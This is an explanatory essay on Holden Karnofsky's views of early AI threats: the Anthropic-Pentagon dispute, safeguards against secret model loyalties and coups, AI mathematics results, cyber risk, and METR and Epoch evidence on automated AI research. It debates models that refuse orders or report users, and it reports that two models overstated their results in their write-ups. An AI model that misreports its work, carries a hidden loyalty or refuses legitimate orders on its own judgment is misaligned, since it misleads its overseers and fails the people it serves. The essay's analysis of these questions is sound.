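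Two courts then disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, which *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls its central distinction. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case,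 according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's stated reasons were reliability and civil rights, and the reports include no argument about coups. Its two limits would still protect the people whose refusal makes coups difficult. A ban on autonomous weapons means a person still decides whether to fire, and a ban on mass surveillance makes it harder for a government to find and stop its opponents.

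The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army that needs a supplier's permission has given that supplier some power over national defence. Anyone worried about coups has reason to share this concern, since people at AI companies are among those who might attempt one. But a published limit that the customer can read and reject is much less dangerous than a secret loyalty. The limits also don't let the company give the army orders. At worst, they stop the army from doing something, which could still lead to deaths in a war.

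### Checks on training, and models that refuse

Karnofsky proposed two kinds of safeguard in the interview, and called both "very early thinking". The first would make it hard for anyone to give a model a secret loyalty. An AI company could track every step of training and require a second person to review the data and the reasons for using it before any training. It could also publish a document describing how the model should behave and forbid any training that contradicts it. The rules would bind the chief executive, who could change them only through something like a public decision by the board. Karnofsky also mentioned training two models in parallel and checking whether they diverge.

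The other safeguard is to have the AI refuse to help. The simplest version is law-following AI, which won't break the law no matter who tells it to. Karnofsky credits the idea to the Institute for Law & AI and thinks it is a good starting point, although someone has to decide which country's law applies.

The Pentagon's demand for "every lawful use" could conflict with a law-following model, because the Pentagon presumably expects its own lawyers to decide whether an order is lawful, whereas the model would have to judge for itself. The law may also not be enough protection. Much of Hitler's seizure of power in 1933 had a legal form, including an act of parliament that let his government make laws without parliament. A model that checked only whether orders were legal might have cooperated with much of it.

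Karnofsky also considered models that would do more than refuse, for example by reporting a plot. He raised the main objection, which is that such models would sometimes be wrong and a false alarm could be disastrous for the user. Suppose officials have a million conversations a day with a model, and it mistakes one in 100,000 for a plot. It would report ten innocent conversations every day, while a real plot might occur once in decades. Almost every report would be false, and recipients would soon stop reading them.

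Karnofsky replied that the alternative, AI that cooperates with everyone, "no questions asked", is also bad. Anyone who wants to do something terrible on a large scale today needs many helpers, each with a conscience, and he doubted that people should give that up. He said a good person neither obeys every order nor ignores the chain of command, and he wants AI to fall somewhere between those extremes, probably closer to obedience. He thinks models should at least refuse to help. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that even a small chance of being reported might deter plotters, and that a review process could catch false alarms before they harmed anyone.

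Refusal avoids most of the harm from false reports, but it does not address the appeals court's concern, because a model that wrongly refuses an order in battle could get soldiers killed. A wrong refusal seems much less harmful when the order is to act against a country's own parliament or citizens, since such orders are rarely urgent and soldiers ought to question them anyway. A narrow rule about those orders would reduce the model's military usefulness less than a general instruction to judge whether every order is legal.

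Both safeguards are weaker against a head of state than against a rogue employee. A model's refusal is little use if the plotter can have it retrained, and a government may be able to force a company to do that, or buy from a less scrupulous one. Wiblin asked whether freely available models would undermine the safeguards. Karnofsky replied that other heads of state would have the same models, so this might be all right. Other states' access to the models helps against a bid for world power but does little to protect the leader's own citizens, who have no army for the models to control.

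An army could regain some of the old protection by buying models from several companies and requiring more than one model to take part in any large domestic operation. A plotter would then have to corrupt each model separately, although models with similar training might fail in similar ways. Karnofsky said he had a lot of ideas that might reduce the risk of power grabs somewhat, but no plan that would bring it below 1 per cent.

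## Scientific breakthroughs and the automation of AI research

Karnofsky's third example from 2022 is a narrow AI that solves one crucial problem, such as how proteins interact. This is less alarming than propaganda or robot soldiers. By 2025, he was most worried about the use of AI in AI research.

### Proteins and proofs

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and what it attaches to. When Karnofsky wrote, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could already predict the shapes of most single proteins well. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with DNA or drug molecules, which is a good part of what he imagined. However, it predicts static structures, whereas real proteins move, and it is less reliable for some pairings, such as antibodies and their targets. It is very useful to biologists,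 but it hasn't met Karnofsky's standard of changing the world's strategic situation, partly because a new drug needs years of trials however quickly someone finds the molecule.

Mathematics needs no trials, and in 2026 it became the clearest case of AI transforming one field ahead of the others. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. These were about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model, mostly with a single prompt, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

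OpenAI's model found a way to multiply two n-digit whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps than the previous best method, according to *The Mathocalypse* (2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The previous method took about n log n steps, and most experts believed nobody could do better. For million-digit numbers, that is roughly 20 million steps, compared with about a trillion for the method children learn at school.

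About 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check every step of the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). (Lean is a widely used proof-checking program.) People have to check the other 400 or so by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are still sums of the same products, with minus signs only in the determinant. With 30 rows, each sum has about 3 × 10³² terms, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in roughly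 27,000 steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, who also studies the theory of computation, called the theorem the field's most important result of the year "for now".

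Mathematics probably advanced first because a model can try a proof, have a computer check it and try again without a laboratory. But the effects outside the field seem small so far. The proof that VP ≠ VNP shows that something can't be done, and the gain in multiplication is probably too small to matter on any real computer. A proof that broke common encryption would have much larger effects outside mathematics.

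The results also differ from Karnofsky's 2022 picture. AlphaFold is a specialised system that only predicts molecular structures, while the models behind the 2026 proofs seem to be general ones that also write code and run experiments. If so, a breakthrough in one field may soon be followed by breakthroughs in others, and AI research may be next.

### How Karnofsky ranks the threats

In the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky put the automation of AI research at the top of the main kinds of threat that AI companies' safety policies cover, and cyberattack at the bottom, below even persuasion. Biological weapons worried him more than cyberattack, and he said most of his reasons for playing down cyberattack don't apply to them.

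He tried to connect each speculative threat to harm that has already happened, and he found little precedent for catastrophic cyberattacks. When hackers shut down a power or water plant, the staff usually restart it by hand within hours. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine have done surprisingly little damage. A catastrophic attack on infrastructure would need AI that could replace a whole team of varied experts, and he suspected that such AI would bring bigger problems. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses first. If that failed, society could return to authentication and payment methods like those of 1990, which would be inconvenient but not disastrous.

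He had been more even-handed seven months earlier. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six abilities that should trigger strong precautions, and delays if the precautions weren't ready. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper. He looked for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Two of the six tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattack, and persuasion and AI research have one each. (The paper discloses that his wife's holdings gave him a financial interest in OpenAI as well as Anthropic.)

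He already had doubts about cyberattacks in that paper, writing under both cyber tripwires that the case for very high damage was "probably not as strong" as for some of the other risks. He put the cost of NotPetya, a 2017 attack that was one of the worst on record, at $10 billion, and thought the general trend in damage was downward.

Karnofsky was less dismissive of persuasion. The tripwire is AI that dramatically increases the number of minds changed per dollar. He thought the harm to elections was at least plausibly large enough to justify this tripwire, and he also wanted it as an early warning of more extreme powers. Chen and colleagues later estimated that chatbots cost at best about half as much as adverts, which is presumably not a dramatic enough improvement to meet the tripwire.

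Events in 2026 mostly fit Karnofsky's low rating of cyberattack. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October the security startup Cathedral said that its agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). There is little sign of the catastrophe Karnofsky was talking about, though AI agents can evidently break into systems without permission. The research group Epoch AI described cyber incidents as flat since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in data that Stewart (2026) lists in *The Epoch Brief*. The rating looks weakest for the theft of AI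 models, which might do little financial damage at first but still change who leads the world in AI. Karnofsky himself warned in the Carnegie paper that a state could start far behind, steal a model that can do AI research, and quickly catch up or even pull ahead.

### Why research worries him most

Karnofsky called research and development "the human superpower". Humans are neither strong nor fast, and he thinks they control the planet because they invent things. Similarly, he argued that wars are usually won by the side with more resources or the side defending its own ground, but that better technology can overcome both advantages. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with nearly all the resources and would be defending. Technology is therefore the most likely way for AI, or for a person who controls a great deal of it, to win.

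Extra minds also help research in a way that, in Karnofsky's view, they do not help persuasion. They needn't be superhuman, because AI that only matched good human researchers could still be cheaper and faster, and people could copy it without limit. In the Carnegie paper, he estimated that the top AI teams had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that AI able to replace them could be like hiring hundreds of thousands more.

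Karnofsky singled out AI research for two reasons. Companies are especially likely to train their models for it, so success there would probably be the first sign that AI could do other research, such as designing weapons or robots. Progress could also speed itself up, because better AI would do better AI research. He thinks this could happen even if AI were good at nothing else, and it would bring on the other threats sooner.

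He also had a practical reason. To find out whether AI can do robotics research, someone would have to put great effort into helping it succeed, and he knew of nobody doing that. AI companies make that effort with AI research every day, so the evidence comes without extra work. He suggested using AI research ability as a working definition of artificial general intelligence, a vaguer milestone that many safety promises refer to.

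The companies now collect such evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how much its staff use AI agents, what the agents cost compared with human labour, and how many experiments the company runs. But METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Karnofsky conceded in the interview that there would be problems with making the results public, and these have turned out to be serious.

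### Even odds, and the shortage of chips

Karnofsky thought that if individual AI systems became about as good as human researchers, there was about a 50 per cent chance that the next six to twelve months would bring at least as much progress as the previous several years. He called this a capabilities explosion.

The main objection is that AI companies need computing power as well as ideas. They need chips to run experiments and train models, and a million new researchers would not bring any. If testing an important idea takes a month on all of a company's chips, it would still take a month with a million more researchers.

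Karnofsky accepted that a shortage of chips might eventually stop the acceleration, but not that it would prevent the acceleration from starting. Companies compete for their best few dozen researchers and pay them enormous sums, which would make no sense if chips were the only limit. He also expected a company with plenty of talent and few chips to reorganise and look for improvements that don't depend on long training runs. This argument is persuasive for the first few extra researchers but less so for the millionth, because a company that would pay heavily for one more top researcher may have no use for a hundred thousand.

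Wiblin also pointed out that the number of researchers has grown hugely over the last fifty years, yet progress has not sped up and may even have slowed. Karnofsky agreed that discoveries get harder as a field matures. Galileo could learn new physics by rolling balls down a slope, but physicists now need giant colliders. But he argued that the increase in researchers from AI would be so much larger that it should outweigh this difficulty.

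### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, Karnofsky's employer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is already speeding up the company's research. Anthropic supplied the data and was about to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain from a finding of rapid progress, although such a finding could also prompt regulation. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment.

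A small METR team spent eleven weeks on the study, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark results, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores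 may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would explain the gap.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

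Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, since publishing the methods might speed up the race, but the public has only the conclusion and one disputed index, without the reasons for the 80 per cent figure.

A doubling is also a bigger change than it sounds, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

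1. Progress comes from bigger training runs and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Better methods take both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace with the same chips takes nine times the labour.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the pace takes still more.

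Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra estimates that the effective increase in labour is about tenfold, as if researchers had ten days to work for every day that passed. Anthropic staff informally estimated a twelvefold increase.

The same formula roughly shows how much the chip shortage would hold back a much larger workforce. If a company with 100 researchers gained a million equally good ones and no new chips, its labour would grow about 10,000-fold and its pace about 100-fold, which would still be an explosion. But the formula assumes that labour can always partly make up for missing chips, and nobody has tested that at close to this scale. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

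Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold much like Karnofsky's tripwire. The company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

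### AI that has to invent something

Anthropic's researchers still choose what to work on, so a speedup at Anthropic doesn't show that AI could do the research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether it could. Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the researchers' method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

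The models did badly, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their attempts are weak evidence of whether models can invent such a method themselves.

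This is a single task, and most human researchers would presumably also fail it if asked to match a particular published advance. An AI company can also spend far more than thousands of dollars on an idea. Still, the newest models also have limits on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

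The METR and Epoch findings are compatible, because AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the ideas. Karnofsky described a grey area between AI that can't keep up with human researchers at all and AI that matches them, and the evidence puts current models in that area. His even odds of an explosion apply only once AI matches human researchers, so METR's result doesn't show that one has begun. It does suggest that AI may reach that point sooner than the old rate of progress implied.

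### How long the early period lasts

AI research automation counts as an early application, but it is an odd one because it also brings the early period to an end.

Suppose AI would have needed four more years to match human researchers at the old rate of progress. At twice that rate, it would need two years, or 18 months if the rate doubled again after the first year. At 1.1 times the old rate, the bottom of METR's range, it would still need about three years and eight months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra and Mowshowitz (2026) both point out that if the acceleration keeps compounding, extrapolation gives less than a year to superintelligence or to fully self-improving AI. Both call this extrapolation naive, and it relies on only about a year of data from one company. But it no longer seems safe to assume that the early period will last a decade.

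A short period would affect some uses of AI much more than others. A company can change how its assistant talks about politics in an afternoon, and more than a billion people already use AI. Armies take many years to buy equipment and retrain, so an army made up mostly of robots might not exist until after AI had taken over AI research. In that case, AI might design the robots and plan their introduction, and the people hoping to make them safe would have far less time than they expect.

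Automating AI research would also move important decisions to places where few people can see them. Voters can notice widespread propaganda or armed robots, but the automation of AI research happens inside a few companies, and its first visible product may be a model much better than the last one. A government that waited for obvious social disruption before acting could face the disruption and the general acceleration at the same time.

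Karnofsky himself gives a substantial probability to slower change. If chips or harder problems hold progress back, AI could match human researchers and still take many years to transform everything else. AI persuasion, companions and military robots would then have time to shape society as he imagined in 2022 and 2023. People preparing for early applications can't yet tell whether change will be fast or slow, which favours work that would be useful within a year or two over plans that need ten.
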